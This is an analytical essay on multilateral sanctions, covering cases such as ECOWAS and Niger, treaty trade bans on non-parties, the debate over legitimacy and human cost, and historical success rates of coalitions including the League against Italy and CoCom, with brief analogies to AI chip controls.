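The Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) has claimed broader powers over its members than the OAS did. On 26 July 2023 soldiers led by General Abdourahamane Tiani overthrew Niger's elected president, Mohamed Bazoum. Four days later the leaders of ECOWAS closed their countries' borders with Niger, banned commercial flights to and from it, and suspended trade and financial transactions. They froze the assets Niger's government held in the region's central and commercial banks, and threatened to use force if the soldiers did not restore Bazoum within a week. Nigeria cut off the electricity exports that had supplied about 70 per cent of Niger's power.

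Niger had agreed to be subject to ECOWAS sanctions, but perhaps not to a nearly complete closure of borders, trade and finance. Article 77 of the 1993 ECOWAS treaty lets the organisation suspend loans, project funding and voting rights when a member fails to meet its obligations. In a 2001 protocol on democracy, the members declared "zero tolerance" for power obtained by unconstitutional means, but the protocol's most severe penalty is suspension from decision-making. A 2012 act on sanctions widened the list of penalties, though it is arguable whether it supports such a broad closure. Niger is also landlocked, and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives it a right of transit to the sea through its neighbours, on terms to be agreed with them.

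Niger's military government asked the ECOWAS Court of Justice to suspend the sanctions. In December 2023 the court refused, holding that a government that had taken power unconstitutionally could not sue on Niger's behalf. The court therefore did not decide whether Niger had consented to measures this severe.

The sanctions did great damage to Niger, one of the world's poorest countries. Lorries carrying food and medicine waited for weeks at the border with Benin, and the price of rice rose sharply within a month. Niger missed debt payments because it could not use the regional financial market. In October 2023 the military government cut planned spending for the year by 40 per cent. Some of these losses arose because Western governments had suspended aid after the coup.

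Bazoum did not return to office. On 28 January 2024 Niger, Mali and Burkina Faso, all under military rule, announced that they were leaving ECOWAS immediately. They called its sanctions illegal and inhumane, and accused it of serving foreign powers. On 24 February ECOWAS lifted the border closures, the flight ban, the trade and financial restrictions and the asset freezes, citing humanitarian reasons. The three states still left. Withdrawal takes a year under Article 91 of the ECOWAS treaty, and theirs took effect on 29 January 2025. In March 2025 Tiani was sworn in as president for a five-year term.

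The threat of invasion and the three governments' hostility to France also contributed to the withdrawals. But the episode shows how much a regional organisation's authority depends on its members wanting to stay. ECOWAS could bind Niger only because Niger had joined, and it lost that power over three countries within eighteen months of using it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) allows an even quicker exit. A party may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, as North Korea claimed when it announced its withdrawal in 2003.

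### The Arab League and Syria

The Arab League imposed comparable sanctions on Syria with much less legal basis in its founding treaty. In November 2011, as President Bashar al-Assad's forces were killing protesters, the League suspended Syria from its meetings. On 27 November, nineteen of its twenty-two members approved a travel ban on senior officials, a freeze on government assets, an end to dealings with Syria's central bank, and a halt to trade with the government except in essential goods.

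The Arab League's 1945 Pact allows the other members to expel a state that neglects its obligations, but it does not mention trade bans or asset freezes. Under the original Pact, a majority decision binds only the members that accept it. Iraq and Lebanon, two of Syria's neighbours, refused to apply the sanctions, so Syria kept important trade routes.

Arab governments could still defend many of the measures as retorsion, but the halt to trade was harder to defend because Syria belonged to the Greater Arab Free Trade Area. If its members had promised to admit Syrian goods, the Pact did not release them from that promise. Regional organisations therefore differ considerably in how much authority they provide. Syria had never agreed to economic sanctions, while the dispute in West Africa was over how much Niger had agreed to.

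### Trade restrictions on states that do not join

Some treaties restrict trade with every state that has not joined them. These rules need no vote, no finding that anyone broke the law, and no consent from the outside state, because they govern only the parties' own trade. The outside state can end the restriction by joining. Several draft treaties on AI use the same approach.

**Ozone-depleting substances.** The 1987 Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the CFCs then used in refrigerators and aerosol cans. Article 4 required parties to stop importing CFCs from non-parties from 1990 and to stop exporting CFCs to them from 1993. A later annex extended the import ban to products containing CFCs, including refrigerators and car air conditioners. The parties also considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as some electronics, but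 decided that this was impractical because customs officers could not identify such goods.

The drafters wanted to stop producers from escaping the controls by moving to countries outside the treaty. The restrictions also gave the remaining outsiders a stronger reason to join each time another country did. If countries with a fifth of the world market have joined, an outsider that exports refrigerators can still sell to the other four-fifths. Once countries with nine-tenths of the market have joined, it can sell only to the remaining tenth.

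Every UN member had ratified the protocol by 2009. South Korea, which had a growing CFC industry and exported cars and appliances, joined in 1992 and is often cited as an example of the trade rules' effect. But the protocol also gave developing countries ten extra years to meet its limits, and in 1990 the parties created a fund to pay these countries' costs. China then joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Cheaper substitutes were also becoming available, so the effect of the trade rules alone is hard to measure.

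Non-parties that belonged to the GATT could have objected to the import and export bans. The most likely defence was its Article XX, which permits measures necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health, and measures to conserve exhaustible natural resources. Countries using it may not discriminate arbitrarily between states in the same situation. The protocol helps to satisfy this condition because its parties may exempt a non-party that proves it is meeting the same limits, so a state's treatment depends on its conduct rather than on whether it has signed.

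No state brought a case against Article 4, but WTO judges later considered a similar problem. In 1998 they ruled against the way the United States applied a ban on shrimp caught without devices that let sea turtles escape, partly because it had negotiated seriously with some exporting countries but not others. In 2001 they accepted a revised version after the United States had tried in good faith to reach an agreement with the countries it had neglected. A coalition that restricts trade with outsiders would have a better defence if it had first offered them membership on fair terms.

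**Chemical weapons.** The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sorts chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents and other substances with few peaceful uses, which parties may transfer only to other parties. Schedule 2 includes chemicals with some commercial value, such as thiodiglycol, which is used to make both inks and mustard gas. The convention has barred parties from trading these with non-parties since April 2000. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in large quantities, and parties may export them to non-parties only with a certificate that the buyer will not use them for weapons or resell them.

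These rules gave chemical companies a reason to want their governments to join. Before the US Senate voted on the treaty in April 1997, the American industry association warned that staying out could cost its members as much as $600 million a year in sales. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26, five days before it entered into force. The industry's support probably helped, but senators also had security reasons for approving it, and the United States had already decided to destroy its chemical weapons.

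The Chemical Weapons Convention now has 193 parties. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are not among them, which suggests that losing some chemical trade matters less to a government that thinks its security is at stake. Syria had been subject to the convention's trade rules for years, but it joined only in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus and an American threat of air strikes.

Under WTO law, parties to the treaty can rely on the health exception in Article XX of the GATT for these restrictions or, as with restrictions on some chip exports, on the GATT's security exception. The treaty's near-universal membership would help show that the restrictions are not disguised protection for domestic industry.

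**Nuclear supplies.** Article III of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) forbids members to supply nuclear material, or equipment specially designed for processing it, to any state without nuclear weapons unless international inspectors monitor the material. Article IV entitles members to the fullest possible exchange of peaceful nuclear technology. But at first, a state outside the treaty could buy a reactor by accepting inspections of that reactor alone, and keep the rest of its programme secret.

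India's nuclear test in 1974 used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which adopts common guidelines by consensus. In 1992 they agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to states that accept inspections of all their nuclear facilities. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons already had to accept these inspections, so the change removed a large advantage of staying out of the treaty.

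Argentina and Brazil, which both relied on foreign nuclear technology, joined the NPT in 1995 and 1998. But their new civilian governments had already agreed in 1991 to inspect each other's facilities, before the suppliers tightened their rules. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined the NPT.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines are not a treaty, so they cannot override a supplier's existing obligations, and each government applies them through its own export licences. A WTO member that refuses a sale can cite the security exception for nuclear materials. The greater weakness has been political. In September 2008, the group exempted India from the requirement for full inspections at the request of the United States. India agreed to open its civilian reactors to inspectors but kept its weapons and military facilities. It then signed supply agreements with France, Russia and the United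 States, and still has not joined the NPT.

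## Why are these sanctions accepted by some states and rejected by others?

A coalition can have a sound legal case for sanctions and still fail to persuade most governments. India, Brazil and South Africa declined to join the Western sanctions on Russia, including measures that need no legal justification, such as entry bans. Each had practical reasons. India, for example, was buying discounted Russian oil. But many governments also think that a group of states should not punish another state without the Security Council's authorization.

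### The argument over legitimacy

Defenders of coalition sanctions think a permanent member's veto can stop the UN from ordering measures against it, but that the Charter does not require other states to keep trading with it. If sanctions were acceptable only with the Council's approval, a permanent member could invade its neighbour and veto every resolution about the war, and other states would still have to sell it machine tools and buy its oil. Speaking as Britain's human rights ambassador, Sanders (2026) said in *UN Human Rights Council 61* that her country uses sanctions against serious violations of international law, "particularly when the Security Council cannot act". Franchini sees a similar role for sanctions that extend the territorial reach of measures the Council has already ordered.

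Defenders also argue that common rules need some response when a state breaks them. If a conquest goes unpunished, other governments with claims on their neighbours' land may be more willing to use force. An invader can ignore a protest, and a war against it could kill far more people than the invasion, so sanctions may be the only serious option left. A coalition can also reverse sanctions later, unlike a bombing.

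Critics ask who decides which invaders to punish. Western governments sanctioned Russia over Ukraine, but no comparable coalition sanctioned the United States and Britain for invading Iraq in 2003. Strydom (2022) describes powerful states increasingly using such measures to show displeasure with other governments' domestic or foreign policies, not only to respond to aggression. Weak states have little ability to retaliate with similar measures.

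Defenders answer the charge of selectivity by arguing that a burglar cannot escape conviction by pointing to burglars the police never caught. Critics reply that police and courts are supposed to be independent, whereas a coalition accuses, judges and punishes, often with commercial or military interests in the result. Selectivity does little to show that sanctioning Russia was wrong, but it weakens a coalition's claim to act for the international community. A coalition that punished one state for training a risky AI model while its own members trained similar ones would face the same objection.

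Critics of coalition sanctions also value the Council's procedure because it requires states seeking sanctions to persuade more than their allies. At least four elected members must support any sanctions, and most elected seats go to Africa, Asia and Latin America, whereas a coalition needs only like-minded states to agree. Defenders of coalition sanctions reply that the Council has never sanctioned a permanent member and that permanent members also shield their allies. This argument is persuasive when a permanent member is the aggressor or is protecting one. It was less persuasive over Zimbabwe, whose neighbours had asked for sanctions to end.

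Some governments object to sanctions mainly when others impose them. On 20 December 2012, Russia voted for a UN General Assembly resolution against unilateral coercive measures. Eight days later, its president signed a law that allowed entry bans and asset freezes against Americans accused of violating Russians' rights. Egypt joined three Gulf states in cutting off Qatar in 2017. In October 2026, it was one of 28 states, led by China, that demanded an end to unilateral coercive measures, according to Xinhua's *28 countries call for end to unilateral coercive measures at UN* (2026).

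Critics also dispute the comparison with war. Most states that impose sanctions were never going to invade, so the realistic alternative was diplomacy or doing nothing. Because sanctions look mild, governments use them often and leave them in place for decades, as the United States has done with Cuba since the early 1960s.

### The human cost

Whether sanctions are mild depends on how they affect the people living under them. *Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality* (Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot, 2025), published in *The Lancet Global Health*, compared death rates at different ages in 152 countries between 1971 and 2021.

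Senders tend to sanction countries already suffering from war, misrule or economic collapse, so simply comparing countries with and without sanctions would mislead. The three economists used several methods to separate the effect of sanctions from these troubles. They gave more weight to unsanctioned countries that resembled the sanctioned ones in measured respects, a technique called entropy balancing. They tested whether sanctions helped to predict later changes in mortality, known as Granger causality. They also tracked death rates in the years before and after sanctions began.

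Researchers linked unilateral sanctions to about 564,000 deaths a year, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 368,000 to 761,000. Death rates rose most among children under five, by about 9 per cent. Economic sanctions and American sanctions had the strongest effects, while UN sanctions had no statistically significant effect. CEPR's *Sanctions Are as Deadly as Armed Conflicts* compares the yearly death toll to that of war and suggests that American sanctions may be deadlier because they often target a country's whole economy.

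Sajadi, Moradi-Lakeh and colleagues (2025) called the evidence compelling in *Beyond national resilience*, a letter to the same journal. But it is still uncertain how much of the increase sanctions caused. Entropy balancing corrects only for measured differences. Venezuela's economy was collapsing before the United States restricted its borrowing in 2017, and economists still disagree about how many of the later deaths to attribute to sanctions. Granger causality shows only what came first, so if a sender imposes sanctions because a country is already in crisis, they will precede deaths they did not cause.

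The contrast with UN sanctions is also uncertain. The Council has imposed fewer sanctions than states have imposed on their own, which makes any effect harder to detect, and the United States often adds measures to the Council's. Both kinds were in force against Iran before 2015. *Sanctions are not a humane alternative to war*, an Al Jazeera article by health researchers, argues that sanctions in that period wrecked the country's health system, but it would be difficult to separate the damage done by the Council's sanctions from the damage done by Washington's. An earlier study by the economists Jerg Gutmann, Matthias Neuenkirch and Florian Neumeier found the opposite pattern. They estimated that an average episode of UN sanctions shortened life expectancy by 1.2 to 1.4 years, and an episode of American sanctions by 0.4 to 0.5 years.

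Mortality figures from sanctioned countries need checking too. In 1999 a UNICEF survey carried out with Iraq's government suggested that child mortality had doubled in most of the country under UN sanctions. Later surveys found no such rise, and in 2017 the demographers Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli concluded that the government had manipulated the data.

The 2025 study has three authors, two of whom work at CEPR, a Washington research institute that has long opposed American sanctions. That is no reason to dismiss the result, though replication by others would help. Broad economic sanctions probably do raise mortality in poor countries, but the figure of 564,000 is an estimate based on contestable assumptions, not a count. It also leaves out any lives that sanctions saved by shortening a war or deterring another one.

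A sanction's legality is a poor guide to the harm it does. Ending voluntary aid is among the easiest sanctions to justify in law, yet a 2025 Stanford study found that aid sanctions lasting five years or more can cancel out 64 per cent of a poor country's progress in reducing maternal mortality and 26 per cent of its progress in reducing deaths of children under five. A ban on selling AI chips to a rich country would be harder to defend under trade law but far less likely to cause deaths.

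### How states vote

Most UN members vote against unilateral coercive measures whenever the question comes up.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights and unilateral coercive measures, Assembly committee, 2024 | 127 | 55 | 0 |
| International day against unilateral coercive measures, Assembly, June 2025 | 116 | 51 | 6 |
| Economic coercion of developing countries, Assembly, December 2025 | 127 | 14 | 38 |
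| Human rights effects of unilateral coercive measures, Human Rights Council, March 2026 | 28 | 17 | 1 |
| US embargo of Cuba, Assembly, 2024 | 187 | 2 | 1 |
| US embargo of Cuba, Assembly, October 2025 | 165 | 7 | 12 |
| US embargo of Cuba, Assembly, October 2026 | 130 | 17 | 25 |

The resolution on human rights divides states most sharply. No state abstained when the committee voted on it in 2024, according to the United Nations. The latest version is the UN General Assembly's *Human rights and unilateral coercive measures*, from the 2025–26 session. The proposal for an international day against such measures met almost as much opposition. Kazakhstan, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, which have close dealings with both Russia and the West, were among the six states that abstained on that proposal, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Proclaims 4 December International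 Day against Unilateral Coercive Measures*.

The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Texts of Its Third, Second, Sixth Committees* shows that far fewer states opposed the resolution on developing countries. Abstaining may let a government object to economic coercion of poor countries without conceding that its own sanctions are wrong.

Uganda introduced the 2026 resolution in the Human Rights Council on behalf of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries (United Nations, *61st regular session of the Human Rights Council*, 2026). Iceland's delegation objected that the text did not clearly distinguish between types of sanctions or account for how narrowly some are targeted (Iceland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, *HRC61*, 2026). Sanders made a similar objection, saying that calling every measure unlawful hides the difference between holding a government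 to account and abusing power.

The complaint is partly fair when applied to the UN's special rapporteur on the subject. The Human Rights Council created the post in 2014 despite Western opposition. In a 2021 report Alena Douhan, who took up the post in 2020, limited the term to unauthorised measures that break the sender's obligations and that the law of state responsibility does not excuse. Every measure that meets this definition is unlawful, so the dispute is over which sanctions meet it, and Douhan thinks most do. After visiting Syria in 2022 she called for unilateral sanctions to be lifted immediately, saying that they were deepening poverty and obstructing reconstruction. A collection edited by Douhan (2025) has chapters on double standards and on over-compliance, in which banks and companies refuse even permitted business.

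The resolutions do not make sanctions illegal. Hofer found in 2017 that the resolutions did not meet the criteria for customary law, though she thought the split between developed and developing states was too important to dismiss.

The votes on Cuba concern only the American embargo. Many governments that sanction Russia have voted against it, largely because it also penalises foreign companies. In 2026 the EU again criticised the embargo's effects outside the United States, while holding Cuba's government partly responsible for the island's crisis, according to UA.News' *UN General Assembly calls on US to lift embargo against Cuba* (2026).

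Support for Cuba in the UN General Assembly's vote on the US embargo has fallen quickly. Poland, speaking also for Czechia and the Baltic states, abstained because of Cuba's support for Russia's war (Mishra, *Amid shifting alliances, General Assembly demands end to US embargo on Cuba*, 2025). A year later, the resolution against the embargo won its fewest votes since 1995 (The Straits Times, *Cuba wins UN vote against US embargo with weakest backing*, 2026). Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and South Korea switched to abstaining, and Colombia, Slovenia and the United Arab Emirates voted against it (Bloomberg, *US Wins Over 23 More Countries in UN Vote Against Cuba Embargo*).

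AP's *UN condemns US economic embargo of Cuba though more nations sit out* links the increase in nations sitting out the vote to an American campaign to influence it. Cuba's president called the campaign blackmail. Several Latin American countries had also elected conservative governments, and Chile and Peru cited human rights in Cuba. None of this shows that governments now consider the embargo lawful, and critics can cite the lobbying as another example of a powerful state using its power to influence others.

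### How large is the coalition against Russia?

About 45 governments joined the sanctions on Russia after its 2022 invasion of Ukraine. The group includes the EU's 27 members, the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan, Australia, New Zealand, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Switzerland and Norway. Several of the EU's neighbours still follow its decisions. In July 2026, Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Iceland, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Ukraine aligned with a new EU listing of 11 people and five entities, according to Global Sanctions' *EU statements on 3rd country alignment with EU measures* (2026).

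Fewer than a quarter of UN members belong to this coalition. In 2024 they had about 15 per cent of the world's population and close to 60 per cent of its output at market exchange rates, or roughly 40 per cent after adjusting for price differences. These shares are approximate, and they include states that adopted only a limited set of measures, such as Singapore.

The states imposing sanctions can therefore say that most of the world economy is on their side, while critics can say that most states and most people are not. A coalition's economic weight is a good guide to how much it can hurt its target, but a poor guide to consent. Not all the states that stayed out reject the sanctions in principle. Many of the 141 states that deplored Russia's invasion of Ukraine in the UN General Assembly depended on Russia for fuel, fertiliser or weapons.

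### What might win wider acceptance

Independent evidence can help persuade other states to accept sanctions. In October 2020 the EU sanctioned Russian officials over the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, after the inspectors who monitor the Chemical Weapons Convention found a nerve agent in his blood. Governments that distrusted the EU could consult the inspectors' findings. By contrast, false American claims about Iraq's weapons in 2003 left many governments wary of intelligence they cannot check. No international body has the power to inspect AI companies, so a coalition would have to publish its own technical evidence or persuade others to create an inspectorate.

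Humanitarian exemptions address the harm to civilians more directly. In December 2022 the Security Council exempted humanitarian aid from the asset freezes it had ordered, and the United States, Britain and the EU then added similar exemptions to many of their own sanctions. A written exemption does not guarantee that supplies arrive. After the February 2023 earthquake in Syria, the United States issued a six-month licence for relief payments, even though it maintained that its sanctions already allowed aid. A coalition would be more convincing if it let independent monitors report whether payments for food and medicine were getting through.

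People on a sanctions list can sometimes challenge the decision in court. In April 2024 the EU's General Court annulled the listings of the Russian businessmen Petr Aven and Mikhail Fridman for the first year of the war in Ukraine, because the EU had not shown enough evidence against them. Both stayed under sanctions because the EU had renewed their listings in later decisions. In 2025 Britain's Supreme Court upheld the asset freeze on another businessman, Eugene Shvidler, and gave ministers wide discretion. Judicial review protects only those named on a list, so a family that cannot buy medicine because of a trade embargo usually has nobody to sue.

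Clear conditions for ending sanctions make it easier to believe that the states imposing them want a change of conduct. In 1986 the US Congress set five conditions for lifting its sanctions on South Africa, including the release of Nelson Mandela, and President George H. W. Bush lifted them in 1991 after deciding that the government had done enough. The 1996 Helms-Burton Act allows a president to suspend the Cuba embargo only once a transitional government is in place, as UA.News notes. Cuba's present leaders could change most of their policies and still not qualify, which supports the charge that the embargo is meant to remove them. EU sanctions usually lapse after six or twelve months unless member states renew them, so governments at least have to reconsider them regularly.

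In *An Exploration of the General Assembly's Troubled Relationship with Unilateral Sanctions*, Rebecca Barber considers how the Assembly might recommend sanctions again without contradicting its past condemnations. Guidelines on which sanctions are acceptable could help, and part of their text could come from a draft declaration that Idriss Jazairy, Douhan's predecessor, published in 2018. The draft drew on the work of a UN human rights committee, which considers that an outside power that takes on even partial responsibility for conditions in a country must do all it can to protect the population's economic and social rights. The Assembly could add rules on evidence, exemptions, review and expiry. Its past condemnations leave room for it to recommend sanctions, because the resolution on developing countries objects to measures that the UN's "relevant organs" have not authorised, and the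 Assembly is arguably one of those organs.

To reach agreement, states that condemn unilateral coercive measures would have to concede that some sanctions are acceptable without Security Council approval, and states that impose sanctions would have to accept standards that their targets could cite against them. Some governments would probably refuse. The 28 states that China spoke for in October 2026 want all unilateral coercive measures lifted immediately and unconditionally, so even a coalition that followed every guideline might not satisfy them.

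## How often have coalition sanctions worked, and does a larger coalition help?

In 1935 about fifty states, most of the world's independent countries, agreed to sanction Italy for invading Ethiopia, but Italy still conquered it. Researchers who have counted cases estimate that sanctions succeed between about 5 and 35 per cent of the time, and they disagree about whether larger coalitions do better. Three well-documented coalitions help explain why it is hard to judge whether sanctions have worked.

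### The League of Nations against Italy, 1935–36

Italy invaded Ethiopia on 3 October 1935. Both countries belonged to the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, whose founding treaty required members to cut economic relations with any member that went to war in breach of it. Each government had to pass its own laws to do this, so a committee of members drafted common proposals. The proposals covered arms sales and loans to Italy, imports from it and certain exports to it. In the Irish Statute Book's text, the ban on lending extended to "all banking or other credits to or for the Italian Government".

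The committee chose which exports to ban largely by whether League members controlled the supply. It added nickel at the suggestion of Canada, which had about 80 per cent of world output, according to the United Press Association's *The Sanctions*. It left out steel, pig iron, copper, cotton and oil because Italy could buy them elsewhere, notably from the United States, which had never joined the League. *A History of Early Twentieth Century Ethiopia* adds that the arms ban hardly mattered, since Italy made its own weapons, and that the bans on loans and imports could work only if the war outlasted Italy's gold reserves.

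The coalition also had gaps near Italy's borders. Austria and Hungary refused to take part, and Switzerland would not support the ban on imports. *Embargo on Key Products to Italy*, a press report of October 1935, describes a proposal that League members import less from non-members that took over their lost trade with Italy, but the committee decided to drop any reference to non-members. Even so, Anthony Eden, Britain's minister for League affairs, told an audience in Edinburgh that some fifty nations had acted collectively for the first time in history (*Oil Sanctions*).

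The League spent the winter debating whether to add oil to its sanctions. Its experts reported in February 1936 that a universal embargo would take about three and a half months to work. American law, however, let President Roosevelt stop arms sales but not oil sales, and The New Zealand Herald's *Oil Sanctions* (1936) called the prospects "far from promising" unless that changed. Banning League members' ships from carrying oil would not have helped either, because Italy had enough tankers to fetch all it needed from the United States, according to the United Press Association's *The Oil Sanctions*. Britain and France also feared that an oil embargo would drive Italy to attack them or to ally with Germany.

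The sanctions took effect on 18 November 1935. Italian troops entered Addis Ababa, Ethiopia's capital, on 5 May 1936, and the League lifted the sanctions on 15 July. Mussolini had used them to rally Italians behind the war and blame foreigners for economic hardship (EBSCO's *League of Nations Applies Economic Sanctions Against Italy*).

Historians still ask whether an oil embargo would have made the sanctions against Italy succeed. *The 1935 Sanctions against Italy* (2006) uses Italian industrial data to estimate the effect of embargoes that the League never imposed. Italian industry could have survived without the League's coal as long as Germany kept supplying it, but an oil embargo that included residual oils would have hurt Italy badly. If the experts were right, an oil embargo that started in November would have taken effect by early March, but one that started in mid-February would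 have come too late. Mussolini reportedly told Hitler that an oil embargo would have stopped him within about a week, which does not fit the experts' figures.

### CoCom and the communist bloc, 1949–94

The Western allies set up CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, in November 1949. They wanted to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet Union and its allies, and did not expect the Soviet government to change its policies as a result. CoCom began work in January 1950 with the United States and six Western European countries as members. It eventually had seventeen members, including Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland.

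CoCom had no treaty and no power to punish anyone. The US Office of Technology Assessment's *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979) describes it as a gentlemen's agreement whose members followed rules they had adopted unanimously. Officials met secretly in Paris and kept three lists, covering weapons, nuclear materials, and "dual-use" goods with civilian and military uses. The lists grew from 86 items in 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, then shrank to 118 by July 1958 as European governments pressed for more trade.

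In the early years, American aid helped hold the group together. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion, more than three times the value of Western Europe's trade with the East. A 1951 law required the president to cut off aid to countries that sold banned goods, though no president ever did. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid, and the threat of cutting off aid had lost most of its force.

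After Chinese troops entered the Korean War, the allies created a separate committee, ChinCom, whose list of export controls on China was longer than the Soviet one. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* contrasts ChinCom's embargo, which was meant to punish China for its actions in Korea, with CoCom's long-term competition. The gap between the lists, known as the China differential, lasted for four years after the fighting ended. In 1957 Britain announced that it would no longer apply the stricter list, and the other allies soon abandoned it too. Under the consensus rule, no member had to accept new controls it opposed, but the rule could not make members keep existing controls.

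Members could also ask for permission to sell a listed item. The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977. CoCom considered 1,087 requests in 1977 and rejected 31, and the United States objected in 30 of those 31 cases. Yet American companies made about half of all requests, mostly for computers. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) describes how the American requests encouraged other governments to seek more exceptions. An American sale of machines for grinding precision ball bearings probably helped the Soviet Union make its missiles more accurate.

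Companies also broke the rules. In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union four machines for cutting ship propellers. The machines could move along nine axes at once, and CoCom banned exports of machine tools with three or more. Toshiba Machine told the Japanese government that the machines had only two. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned manufacturer, supplied the computer controls and said they were for less capable equipment. In 1983 Toshiba Machine sold four smaller machines, disguised as drilling equipment. All eight went to a shipyard in Leningrad, which used them to make quieter propellers for submarines.

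Toshiba Machine had earlier refused such orders. According to Lind and Mastanduno, it changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling the Soviets similar equipment. A Norwegian investigation later also named suspected violators in France, West Germany, Italy and Britain (Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*).

It took years to establish what had happened. The CIA's *The Toshiba Case* (1990), an intelligence officer's personal account, dates the first American evidence to 1986. Japan denied the allegations for about a year before admitting a breach in mid-1987. It then barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) puts the penalty at more than $100 million. Estimates of the cost to the US Navy run from $1 billion to $100 billion, a range too wide to give much idea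 of the real damage. Soviet submarines had also begun to get quieter before the machines arrived.

The Soviet Union remained a military rival for four decades despite CoCom. It is less clear whether CoCom slowed Soviet progress. Maurice Mountain, who ran the Pentagon's export controls, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics contributed to an American lead of two to five years, though he was judging his own programme. The US Defense Department later calculated that Soviet purchases and theft had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later.

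ChinaTalk concludes of CoCom that "for all intents and purposes, it worked". Lind and Mastanduno give more weight to the Soviet economy, which was bad at absorbing and spreading even the technology it obtained. Their view fits the evidence better, because the Soviet Union stayed behind in fields where it had acquired a great deal of Western equipment. CoCom probably added to a Soviet lag that had other causes, but nobody can say by how many years.

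### The Arab oil embargo, 1973–74

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973 to recover territory it had captured in 1967. On 17 October Arab oil ministers agreed in Kuwait to cut production by at least 5 per cent a month until Israel withdrew from that territory. Two days later President Nixon asked Congress for $2.2 billion in aid for Israel, and Saudi Arabia and the other Arab producers stopped shipping oil to the United States. They soon extended the embargo to the Netherlands, and later to Portugal, Rhodesia and South Africa.

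The embargo itself was easy to get around. International oil companies sent Arab oil to permitted destinations and redirected Iranian, Nigerian and other non-Arab oil to embargoed ones, so importing countries shared the shortage fairly evenly. The production cuts did far more harm, even though Iraq refused to join them. By January 1974 the official price of Gulf oil had risen from about $3 a barrel to nearly $12.

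The high price also kept the coalition together. States that impose sanctions usually lose some trade, but the Arab producers earned much more by selling less oil.

In November 1973 the European Community and Japan issued statements calling for Israel to end its occupation. In January 1974 the United States brokered an agreement under which Israeli troops withdrew from the Suez Canal. Most producers lifted the embargo on the United States in March, after five months, and the one on the Netherlands that summer. Israel still held nearly all the territory it had captured in 1967, and American military aid continued.

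The embargo failed by the standard the ministers set in October. It was more successful at changing European and Japanese policy, and it led the US government to treat Arab–Israeli diplomacy as urgent, although the war alone might have done that. A researcher who has to record a single result in a database could reasonably choose either failure or partial success.

### Counting successes

The best-known count of successful sanctions comes from *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by the economists Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott. They score each case from one to four on how far the sender got the result it wanted, and from one to four on how much the sanctions contributed. They then multiply the two scores and count a product of nine or more as a success. A partial result (three) to which sanctions contributed substantially (three) is therefore a success, but a complete result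 (four) to which they contributed little (two) is not.

Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott found that about 34 per cent of cases succeeded. Later updates have hardly changed the figure. A table in Cato Unbound, which covers 1914 to 2014, lists 76 successes and 148 failures.

Robert Pape, an American political scientist, re-examined the 40 successes that an earlier edition of the study had found among 115 cases, and accepted only five. He counted a success only if the target conceded a significant part of the demand after the sanctions began and no other explanation was more convincing. Of the 35 he rejected, he judged that force had decided 18, the target had never conceded in eight, six were trade disputes rather than attempts to change a government's political conduct, and three were unclear.

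Most of this disagreement is about what sanctions are for. Hufbauer and his colleagues counted the Allied blockades of Germany in both world wars as successes because economic pressure helped the Allies win. Pape asked whether sanctions could replace war, which the blockades did not do. His question is the better one for a government that hopes to avoid fighting, but his test is strict. Governments rarely concede for a single reason, so the test can give sanctions no credit for an outcome they helped produce.

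Two larger databases have appeared since. The Global Sanctions Database, which starts in 1950, records senders' stated aims and whether they achieved them. The New York Times (2022) reported that senders completely achieved 35 per cent of their aims. Two of the database's creators, Yoto Yotov and Constantinos Syropoulos, told the newspaper that measuring aims and results involves some subjective judgement. A sender that announces modest aims will also look more successful than one that announces ambitious ones.

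| Count | Period | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott, with updates | 1914–2014 | At least a partial result to which sanctions contributed substantially | 34% |
| Pape | 1914–1990 | The target conceded, and no other explanation is more convincing | About 5% |
| Global Sanctions Database | From 1950 | The sender fully achieved a stated aim | 35% |

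The other database, Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES), covers more than 1,400 cases between 1945 and 2005. Unlike most earlier lists, it systematically includes sanctions that governments threatened but never imposed. Many of its cases end in a negotiated settlement in which both sides give something up. Researchers find a much higher success rate when they count these settlements as successes than when they count only concessions by the target.

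### Threats that never become sanctions

Including threats corrects a bias in the older counts. A government that fears sanctions and expects the sender to impose them has a reason to give in before they begin. The governments that end up being sanctioned are disproportionately those that think they can withstand them or that doubt the sender's resolve. A list of imposed sanctions therefore overrepresents difficult cases.

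In the mid-1970s South Korea planned to buy a French plant that could have extracted plutonium for nuclear weapons. The United States threatened to withdraw support for South Korea's civilian nuclear programme, and Canada held back a reactor sale. South Korea cancelled the purchase in early 1976. A researcher who counted only sanctions that fully took effect might miss this success.

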